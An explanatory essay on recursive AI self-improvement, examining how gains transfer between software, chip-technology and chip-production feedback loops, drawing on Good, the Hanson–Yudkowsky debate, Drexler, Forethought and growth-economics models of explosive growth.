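# Transfer Between the Feedback Loops of Recursive AI Self-Improvement

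## What recursive self-improvement is and what transfer means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. It is a feedback loop, meaning that the output of the process later becomes one of its inputs. AI companies already use their models to write training code, run experiments and help design chips, so loops exist in algorithms, training runs and hardware at the same time. The speed of AI progress depends partly on the strength of each loop and partly on transfer, which is the effect of a gain in one loop on the rate of progress in another. Without transfer, each loop can build only on its own gains. If a model that speeds up chip design also helps researchers find better training methods, the two loops reinforce each other.

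### Good's argument and its gaps

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he expected that ultraintelligent machines would one day design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because machine design is intellectual work, such a machine would do it better than people and could produce a successor superior to itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would leave people far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

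Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that no explosion need follow if returns diminish or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better still, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Diminishing returns of this general kind are common. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about growth rates, asking how much more intelligence a system gains when it reinvests the intelligence it has.

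A bottleneck limits how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole project. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic report that human review became the bottleneck once AI wrote more of the company's code.

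Good also treated the design of machines as a single activity, which he could do because he defined his ultraintelligent machine as surpassing people at everything. Real systems improve unevenly. An AI might be excellent at speeding up a chip's software but mediocre at choosing which experiment to run, so it is an open question whether skill or savings in one part of the work carry over to the others.

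### Loose and strict definitions

People use the term recursive self-improvement for very different things. In the loosest sense, it covers any technology that helps to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could describe almost any technology in human history. Blacksmiths, for example, used hammers to make better hammers. AI easily meets this definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, counts automated searches for network designs and AI-assisted hardware design among the weak loops already operating.

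Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement much more strictly, reserving the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They write that AI has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system in later work and later improvement. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), shows that researchers use the word "self-improvement" more broadly. Some apply it to a model that revises an answer before giving it. The first survey's definition excludes this case because the model keeps no change and starts the next question no better than it started the last. Others apply the word to models that train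 on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, or systems that carry out AI research.

Even a long run of lasting gains may not be recursive, because the method that finds them may stay the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about repeated optimisation. In the studies it reviewed, systems kept useful changes and, in limited settings, became better at producing the next change, but the studies did not establish reliably accelerating improvement.

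Whether AI can build its successor and whether progress speeds up are separate questions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation does not guarantee it, since automated researchers can also run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Their rough estimate, made in September 2026, is that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

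*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that explosive growth requires the combined strength of the feedback loops to overcome diminishing returns. Fields of research that would each slow down alone could therefore accelerate together if gains in one transfer to the others.

### How a model is made and run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers choose an architecture, which determines how the calculation runs (most language models use one called the Transformer), and a training algorithm, which gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In pre-training, the first and large training run on general data, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then shapes how the model performs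 tasks and behaves. For example, developers show it good answers, or let it attempt problems and reward successful attempts. To turn the model into an agent, they add an agent scaffold, the surrounding code, tools, prompts and memory that let it search files, run programs and act on the results.

All of this runs on chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a chip, and a faster kernel gets more work out of the same hardware. Companies use computing power, or compute, for training and for inference, which means running the finished model. They also need experimental compute to try out ideas, and this can far exceed the compute used for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training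 runs and about 90 percent for experiments.

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms since 2019 have made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

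*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind such savings into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help at each step, but existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and give much less evidence of how well AI chooses ideas.

### Elasticity

Economists describe how strongly one quantity responds to another with an elasticity: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For an output *Y* and an input *X*,

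ε = ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*.

Suppose a laboratory receives 10 percent more experimental compute, keeps the same staff and models, and then finds improvements 4 percent faster. The elasticity of discovery with respect to experimental compute is about 0.4. If it stayed at 0.4 over larger changes, doubling the compute would multiply the rate of discovery by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Holding the other inputs fixed is the hard part in practice. A laboratory that doubles its compute and its staff in the same year cannot tell from the result which of them helped.

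An elasticity can also measure transfer. It is the percentage by which progress in one loop speeds up when the technology in another loop improves by one percent, so zero means there is no transfer.

### The routes between loops

Economists usually call transfer "spillover". Its simplest form is reuse, in which engineers take a finding or a piece of code from one place and use it in another. For example, the Transformer has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that work on computer vision heavily inspired the use of these connections in language models. That history shows where the idea came from, but not how much it helped. To measure that, researchers have to train the second system with and without the borrowed part, at equal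 compute and at the scale where the result matters. Favaro and Clark report that AI agents far outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

A system may also become better at the work of improving things. An agent that has repaired a hundred training programs may have learned how to trace a fault, and the skill might serve it in chip design. It is easy to mistake a better product for a better producer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates them with a set of inequalities. Let *J*(*L*) be the performance of a learner *L*, such as a robot's control program. Then *J*(*L*′) > *J*(*L*) means only that the new learner acts better. For a training procedure *P* to count as improved, it must turn the same starting learner *L*₀ into a better one with matched resources:

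*J*(*P*′(*L*₀)) > *J*(*P*(*L*₀)).

An improver, one level higher, takes a record of failures *F* and returns a training procedure. Let *I*₀ denote the improver with the knowledge it had before a series of repairs, and *I*₁ the same improver with the knowledge it gained from them. The repairs made it a better improver if the procedure *I*₁(*F*) trains a better learner than *I*₀(*F*) does. The control experiment withholds the acquired knowledge and leaves the improver otherwise unchanged. To demonstrate transfer, experimenters should also draw the failures in *F* from a different kind of work than the earlier repairs, because otherwise the improver may have learned only a set of fixes for one kind of work.

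The broadest possibility is that a more capable model does better research of every kind. One new model could help people write kernels, plan pre-training and lay out chips at the same time. Good evidence would come from randomly assigning comparable research tasks in several fields to teams with the newer or the older model. Chan and colleagues propose comparing humans alone, AI alone and mixed teams, and caution that researchers' own estimates of their speed-up are subjective. Trials that compare AI with no AI measure the value of having a model at all, while the strength of a loop depends on what one further step in capability adds, as Cunningham and colleagues note. They also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in choosing an architecture. A large effect in one field is therefore weak evidence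 of a large effect in others.

A gain in one feedback loop can help another by making more computing power available, even when no knowledge transfers. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for a training run, the company can use the rest for other experiments, and a faster chip adds capacity for all its work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* describes the simplest loop of this type. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

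How much extra compute helps depends on whether research labour can substitute for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but its two models give divergent results. Ho and Whitfill suggest allocating compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing what they discover. Evidence for this route must also include records of where the saved compute went, since a company may use it to serve more customers instead of for research.

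Revenue is a slower channel. A better model earns more money, which the company spends on chips, data and staff for every part of its research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within single firms. The strength of the effect is much less clear, because AI companies finance their spending largely with outside investment, so we can't tell from revenue alone how much a gain in capability added to the budget. To estimate the effect, we would need to know that amount, how the company divided the money, and how the spending affected each loop.

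### When two loops speed up together

Suppose that chips and algorithms both begin to improve faster in the same year. Better chips may have sped up the search for algorithms, or better algorithms may have sped up chip design. Or neither may have affected the other, and a common cause such as increased investment may have driven both. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the past decade, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year. Quantities that all rise this steadily will correlate whether or not they affect one another.

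The effect of more compute can be mistaken for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) raises the possibility that most measured software progress comes from better data, and that much of the rest comes from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory that moved from the smaller run to the larger would see the measured advantage grow about fourfold with no new discovery.

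A steady pace of progress does not rule out transfer either. If chip design becomes harder but better AI models offset the added difficulty, progress continues at its old rate and the models' contribution is not visible in the trend.

Transfer also distorts measurements of a single loop. Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research in language models, meaning the long-run percentage improvement in the technology for each 1% increase in research effort. They measured research effort in two ways. The first, a count of papers on natural language processing, omits the computer-vision research that produced residual connections, which language models use. The second, based on OpenAI's staff and compute, omits the academic work that OpenAI drew on. Including academic inputs in the second measure might well raise the estimate, since they probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

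Researchers can separate these explanations experimentally by changing one loop, holding people, money and compute constant in the other, and comparing the outcome with a control group. Many laboratories can afford to do this with small models. Testing whether an innovation still works at the largest scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and Ho and Whitfill warn that this limits such tests to very few organisations.

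## How AI development divides into feedback loops

To measure transfer, researchers first have to decide where one loop ends and the next begins. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes a coarse division into three loops: software, chip technology and chip production.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

The software loop takes in research labour, experimental compute and the current AI models. It produces any improvement that does not depend on more or better chips, such as a new training algorithm, a better post-training method, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates) or a better way to use compute while a model is answering. Researchers and engineers at AI companies do this work, and their models do a growing part of it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's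 model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company merged, but that choosing research problems remained a bottleneck. One turn of the loop takes about three months, based on Forethought's figure for training a new leading model. Post-training improvements take much less time.

The chip technology loop covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. It yields better chips from the same number of factories. Human specialists do most of this work today, with AI assisting in parts of chip design. Each turn of the loop takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then produce enough chips to make a difference.

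The chip production loop uses physical labour, machinery and raw materials to produce more chips. People and conventional industrial machines now do the mining, construction and factory work. Forethought's central example is a future in which robots do all of it. Each cycle takes years because chip factories take years to build.

These delays affect which loop drives progress. Suppose AI automated software research and chip research on the same day, and the first improved chips arrived 18 months later. If each cycle of the software loop took three months, it would have completed six by then. Forethought concludes that software could drive the vast majority of AI progress in such a period.

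Forethought also expects software research to be the first of the three to be fully automated. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate training data for it from their own operations. Chip research relies more on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, mostly outside AI companies, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

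### How likely each loop is to keep accelerating

Automating a loop speeds it up once. Whether it then keeps accelerating depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a simple system that reinvests a tenth of its output. The system's growth accelerates only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. With 200 units of input, it produces 20 units of output, reinvests 2 and grows by 1 percent. If doubling the input to 400 only doubled the output to 40, growth would stay at 1 percent. If the output instead rose to 80, the system would reinvest 8 units and grow by 2 percent.

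Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop would pass this test on its own once AI has automated it. Past data are mixed. Each doubling of research input came with 0.8 doublings of efficiency in computer chess and 3.5 in automated problem solvers. For AI software as a whole, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought gives the chip technology loop about 65 percent. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects fewer than five because thinking is only part of the input and because experts believe the current kind of chip is approaching its limits, but it still expects more than one.

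The probability is about 80 percent for chip production. Doubling the number of robots at least doubles output, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. Scarce raw materials could reduce this gain, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

The loop that AI will probably automate first is therefore the one least likely to sustain acceleration alone. Forethought's probability of sustained acceleration rises to about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and to about 90 percent for all three loops. These are rough judgements from March 2025 that set aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The software figure comes largely from measured research returns, while the figure for chip production comes from an argument about what fully automated factories could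 do. Nobody has yet observed such factories, so the higher probability does not reflect stronger evidence.

Transfer accounts for much of the difference between Forethought's scenarios. In one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops start slowly afterwards. In another, software improves a millionfold or more, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and factory building. The chip loops then start fast, before the software loop has noticeably slowed.

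### The parts of the software loop

Forethought calls its choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and suggests ways to subdivide them. Software divides fairly naturally into pre-training algorithms, post-training, data, kernels and inference, and agent scaffolds.

Pre-training algorithms include the architecture and the procedure that adjusts the weights in the first large training run. Developers can test an idea quickly on a small model, but the automated researchers benefit only months later, once the company has trained a new large model with it. Post-training starts from an existing model, and developers can implement and test some improvements in a day. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected post-training enhancements improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Forethought counts scaffolds and prompts among these enhancements,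 but they are better treated separately because a new scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Data work means collecting, filtering and generating the examples a model learns from. It serves both stages of training, and its benefits usually arrive with the next training run. They take longer to arrive when the data require physical experiments.

Better kernels and inference methods make the same model cheaper or faster to run. Engineers can test a new kernel by comparing its output and speed with the old kernel's, and they can install it without retraining the model. These improvements help the rest of AI research mainly by freeing compute.

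Agent scaffolds change fastest. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time. The paper's examples range from seconds for designing a better scaffold, through months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips. An agent that rewrote its scaffold every ten seconds could complete more than 700,000 cycles during a three-month training run. But Forethought expects that such rewrites would soon stop helping, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The fastest loops would then depend on transfer from the slower ones. For example, a new model can give the agent more room to improve its scaffold after it has exhausted the gains possible with the old model.

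### How surveys classify self-improving systems

Several surveys from 2026 classify systems by what gets changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates to a model's weights from updates to its scaffold, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and redesigns of the whole scaffold. It describes weight updates as slower and more stable, with gains that spread across varied tasks. Scaffold updates are typically faster and easier to reverse.

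*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses three categories: data, weights and harness (another word for scaffold). It lists 45 systems that used evidence from their own runs to modify one of these, carried the modified version into the next round and reported a result on a named benchmark. The list records only where researchers closed and measured a loop, and leaves out their claims about how widely the improvement would generalise. In 31 of the systems, the loop closed on a target that a machine could check, while the other 14 had open-ended targets. Most of the evidence therefore comes from work where automatic checking is possible, and it may be a poor guide to decisions such as which architecture to use in a very large training run.

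*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* sorts 1,250 papers into broad groups. Of these, 393 cover improvements that a system makes while in use, and 340 cover improvements through training. Another 318 concern the evaluator, meaning whatever determines that one version is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. A further 139 concern automating AI research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

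These categories only partly match the division of the software loop by type of work. Ren and colleagues count both a new training method and better training data as ways of changing the weights. A faster kernel fits neither of their categories because it changes neither the weights nor the scaffold. Forethought's division has no separate category for evaluators, although they could be an important route for transfer. For example, architecture, data and post-training research would all benefit from a more reliable way to predict from a small experiment whether a change will help a large model.

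Classifying systems by what they change can also hide transfer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* acknowledges that a system which improved its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method would appear in three places in the survey's scheme, with nothing to show that these were stages in one system's development. The survey also cites work on "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of how to do research, so it has nothing to carry over to another field.

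### Whether the division is real

The clearest reason to model the loops separately is that some need much more physical work than others. A company can copy a new algorithm to all its data centres within hours, but it has to build each new chip factory. The loops also have different amounts of room to improve. Forethought guesses that before reaching physical limits, software could improve by about 12 factors of ten and chip technology by about 6, while chip production could grow by about 5 factors of ten using energy captured on Earth. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

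Some results also take more time and resources to check than others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some work more than other work. Testing a kernel may take minutes on one chip, but testing a pre-training method at full scale takes a large part of a company's compute, and testing a new manufacturing process requires a working production line.

Differences in delay are a reason to divide AI development into separate loops, but they do not match Forethought's three loops very well. Rewriting a scaffold and pre-training a model both belong to the software loop, but the first may take seconds and the second months. Within chip technology, a factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, while ASML's improvements have to wait until new machines are built and installed. Smaller divisions are often more informative about timing than the three loops.

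The main argument against treating the loops as separate is that one general model can work on all of them. Forethought recognises that this makes the strengths of the loops correlated. If greater intelligence helped little with research, perhaps because most projects were waiting for experiments to finish, all three loops would be weaker than expected. If extra compute did not make AI more intelligent, both chip loops would be weaker too. One measurement can therefore change the estimates for several loops.

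Some systems already work on several parts of software together. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes ASI-Evolve, a single framework that searches for neural network architectures, ways of selecting training data, and algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It combines signals from all three areas into an overall performance measure. This shows that one automated research system can cover areas that people usually treat as separate specialties. But it is weak evidence of transfer, because an overall score can rise even if each search benefits only from its own discoveries. To detect transfer, researchers would have to compare a combined search with three isolated searches that used the same total compute.

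Changes in one part can also force changes in another. An architecture that is efficient in theory may run slowly until someone writes suitable kernels for it, and a new chip may need algorithms adapted to its memory and arithmetic. When a company replaces its base model, it must repeat post-training and often revise the scaffold. Wu and colleagues' *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies such interacting updates as one of the field's central constraints. These interactions can make transfer negative. For example, a scaffold full of workarounds for an old model's weaknesses could hold back a better model.

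The division therefore describes what limits progress better than it describes who does the work. Delays, testing costs and physical requirements differ widely between loops, while the labour increasingly comes from the same few models. A forecast can reasonably give each loop its own delay and its own diminishing returns, but it would be wrong to give each loop an independent supply of research ability.

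### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether there would be separate loops at all. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

In Yudkowsky's view, people have used discoveries to make further discoveries for thousands of years, but with much the same brain. An AI could improve the mind that makes the discoveries. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process capable of greatly improving other processes should, when applied to itself, either stall or take off abruptly ("FOOM"). He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

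*Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the importance of reinvestment with the story of a friend who spends everything he earns. The friend is persuaded to invest and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500. His income is higher, but it doesn't compound. If he reinvested the payments at the same 5 percent, he would have about $16,300 after ten years. Similarly, a tool that makes office workers more productive does little for recursive improvement unless some of the gain goes into making better tools.

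If Yudkowsky is right, transfer should be strong and broad, because the important gains would be in general insight, which would make a system better at work on algorithms, chips and factories. The boundaries between loops would matter mainly because of the physical delays. Researchers can test this view by checking whether a more capable general model speeds up many kinds of research, including kinds its developers didn't specifically train it for.

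Hanson thought in terms of many tools that help improve one another, and he said that one type of tool aids another if people use it when improving the other. Tool A may aid B, B may aid C, and C may aid A. When such a cycle is short and its links are strong, the tools can improve together especially quickly. Hanson believed that these bursts usually run out, and that at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

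Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email. Yet these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed this. He wrote that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

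Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He proposed that human brains had transformed the world and Engelbart's team had not partly because they differed in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The mouse may have saved a lot of time, but little of that time went into inventing better mice or computers. This is a reasonable answer to the historical example, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop would be for any particular AI.

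Hanson's account implies that transfer depends on specific links, so each link has to be measured separately. Better chip-design software, for example, may help chip designers a great deal but data researchers hardly at all. Hanson also argued that one company's gains spread to its competitors when information leaks and when companies share standards or need inputs from one another. A company that studied only its own loops could therefore miss much of the transfer, because its discovery might speed up a competitor's work more than its own.

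The engineer K. Eric Drexler offered a different account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a neural network. In his account, some services help to develop new ones, so AI can improve recursively without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler wrote that "loosely coupled activities are sufficient to advance all aspects of AI technology", as they already do in the research community. His examples included automated searches for network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs should search through.

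In Drexler's account, transfer happens largely because developers look for new uses for whatever works. He said in a 2018 EA Global talk that developers would "pounce" on advances in learning techniques and build them into an ever broader range of services. A later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives the example of automatic differentiation, which computes the adjustments needed to train a neural network. Before it existed, researchers had to derive the mathematics by hand for every family of models. Software such as Theano did this for them, which sped up work on many different models.

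The essay predicts that most transfer will occur where many projects share a bottleneck, such as coding, data preparation, experiment tracking or compute management. A tool that eases one of these bottlenecks helps several fields, but unequally. This view describes present-day AI development better than either side of the 2008 debate does. A single general model now does work that Hanson would have assigned to many separate tools, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But people still direct much of that work and combine the results with those of other software.

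Drexler's account also suggests why transfer may be hard to detect. Amdahl's law implies that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change. An experiment that gives researchers a better coding model but the same compute and data could find a small effect, even if the model would have a large effect once those other limits eased.

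## The mathematics of linked feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues work out how strong the links between loops must be for growth to explode. They use a model from growth economics in which new ideas drive long-run growth. The required strength depends on how fast ideas get harder to find in each field and on how much of the research AI does.

### One loop

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and hold the number of human researchers and chips fixed. The simplest equation for its progress is

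d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and β describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, *S*^(−β), which can behave in three ways.

If β is positive, ideas get harder to find and growth slows. With β = 1, software gains the same amount every year. Starting from 1, it reaches 10 after nine years, by which time its growth rate has dropped from 100 percent a year to 10 percent. If β is zero, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If β is negative, the growth rate keeps rising. With β = −0.5, software that starts at 1 reaches 4 after one year, 100 after 1.8 years and infinity after two, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects a real technology to reach infinity, so the two-year mark is best read as a limit on how long the equation can describe the world.

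Research effort also changes over time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of measuring its effect with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ.

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β, which equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort when both rates are constant.

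Once AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it rises if *r* is greater than 1. Forethought applied the same test to the software loop. The examples below set λ to 1, so *r* equals 1/β.

### Two loops

Now let *H* be computing performance per dollar, and suppose that progress in each field speeds up research in the other:

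d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−βS) × *H*^φS

d*H*/d*t* = *H*^(1−βH) × *S*^φH

The letters S and H after β and φ stand for the software and hardware fields. φS is the transfer from hardware to software, expressed as an elasticity, and φH is the transfer from software to hardware.

Write *g*S and *g*H for the two growth rates. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the growth rates themselves change:

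(1/*g*S) d*g*S/d*t* = φS × *g*H − βS × *g*S

(1/*g*H) d*g*H/d*t* = φH × *g*S − βH × *g*H

Each field gets a push from the other field's progress and a drag from its own. Software accelerates if *g*S/*g*H is below φS/βS, and hardware accelerates if the same ratio is above βH/φH. Both can happen at once only if βH/φH is smaller than φS/βS, which means that

φS × φH > βS × βH.

The growth rates also find their way to a suitable ratio. If software runs ahead, its own drag increases while hardware gets a bigger push, so the ratio falls. If hardware runs ahead, the ratio rises. It settles at (φS + βH)/(βS + φH). From then on, each 1 percent improvement in hardware changes both growth rates by *k* percent, where

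*k* = (φS × φH − βS × βH)/(βS + φH).

Suppose βS = 1 and βH = 0.2. The product of the two transfers then has to exceed 0.2. If they are equal, each has to exceed the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. If the transfer from hardware to software is 1, the transfer from software to hardware only has to exceed 0.2, but if the first is 0.1, the second has to exceed 2.

With both transfers at 0.5, growth explodes, but very slowly. Each doubling of hardware performance raises the growth rates by only about 2 percent. If hardware initially improves at 35 percent a year, roughly the historical pace of chip density, the singularity is about 86 years away, compared with about seven years if both transfers are 1. With both at 0.4, growth gradually fades. Near the threshold, telling an explosion from a slowdown would therefore take a quite precise measurement, though the two would look much alike for decades.

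Transfer in one direction is never enough. If better chips greatly help software research but better software doesn't help chip research, φH is zero and so is the product. Hardware progress then slows under its own diminishing returns, and it helps software less as it slows.

### Any number of loops

With more than two fields, Davidson and colleagues' rule uses a feedback matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each field. In the notation used here, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

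*M*ij = φij/βi,

where φij is the transfer from field *j* to field *i*. The entry is the percentage improvement that a 1 percent gain in field *j* eventually brings about in field *i*, after allowing for diminishing returns there. Growth explodes if

ρ(*M*) > 1,

where ρ is the spectral radius, the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In words, take a set of gains in all the fields, use the matrix to find the further gains they produce, and then repeat the calculation with those. The spectral radius is the factor by which the gains eventually grow or shrink with each repetition.

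In the example with both transfers at 0.5, a 1 percent gain in hardware leads to a 0.5 percent gain in software, which leads to a 1.25 percent gain in hardware because ideas in hardware run out so slowly. The round trip takes two steps, so the spectral radius is the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12.

The rule also covers Hanson's cycle of three tools. No two of them help each other directly, but growth still explodes if the three matrix entries multiply to more than 1. Strong links can make up for a weak one, but if any link is missing, the cycle contributes nothing.

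### How automation links the loops

The transfers described so far would have to be measured, but Davidson and colleagues derive them from automation. Progress in field *j* speeds up field *i* only if AI does some of the tasks in field *i* and progress in field *j* improves AI.

In a simplified version of the model, the supply of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, computing performance per dollar and the value of the chips in use. A 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware provides 1 percent more AI labour. If AI does a fraction *f* of the research tasks in a field, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort there by *f* percent. If no chip research is automated, better software does not increase research effort on chips. At 10 percent automation, doubling software efficiency multiplies that effort by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7 percent.

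AI labour also helps to improve the software it runs on, so the matrix now has entries for each field's effect on itself. Every gain in software or hardware works through the same pool of AI labour, which makes the spectral radius a simple sum. For these two fields, growth explodes if

fS/βS + fH/βH > 1.

With βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, that is fS + 5fH > 1.

Output and investment add an economic loop. When AI makes the economy more productive, there is more money for chips, which supply more AI labour. AI can increase output in two ways. It can do research that improves technology in the wider economy, where it does a fraction fA of the tasks, or it can help produce goods and services, where its fraction is fY. Davidson and colleagues' calibrated condition for explosive growth is

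fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1.

The coefficient for general technology is small because ideas there quickly get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues use a β of 3.1, so 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent. Higher productivity also leads to more investment in machinery, which raises output further. If capital receives about 40 percent of income, this second effect raises the coefficient to roughly the 0.53 in the condition.

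If AI worked only on software, it would have to do about 100 percent of the research to reach the threshold. If it worked only on hardware, 20 percent would be enough. The required share is about 17 percent if AI does the same share of software and hardware research, and about 13 percent if it does the same share of tasks in all four sectors.

Just above the threshold, an explosion takes a long time. In Davidson and colleagues' simulations, automating 15 percent of the tasks in every sector leads to a singularity after about 16 years, and automating 20 percent leads to one after about nine. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years. In that case, full automation of software brings the sum to exactly 1, and the other sectors add about 0.33. Hardware supplies 0.25 of that, even though AI does only 5 percent of the work there.

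These results assume transfer rather than measure it. The baseline calibration sets direct spillovers to zero, so a discovery in chip research helps software researchers only by making AI labour more plentiful. The links between fields come from assuming that a gain in AI labour is equally useful in every field where AI does some of the work. That is roughly true of an algorithm that makes a model cheaper to run, but not of a training method that makes the model better at writing training code without making it better at laying out circuits.

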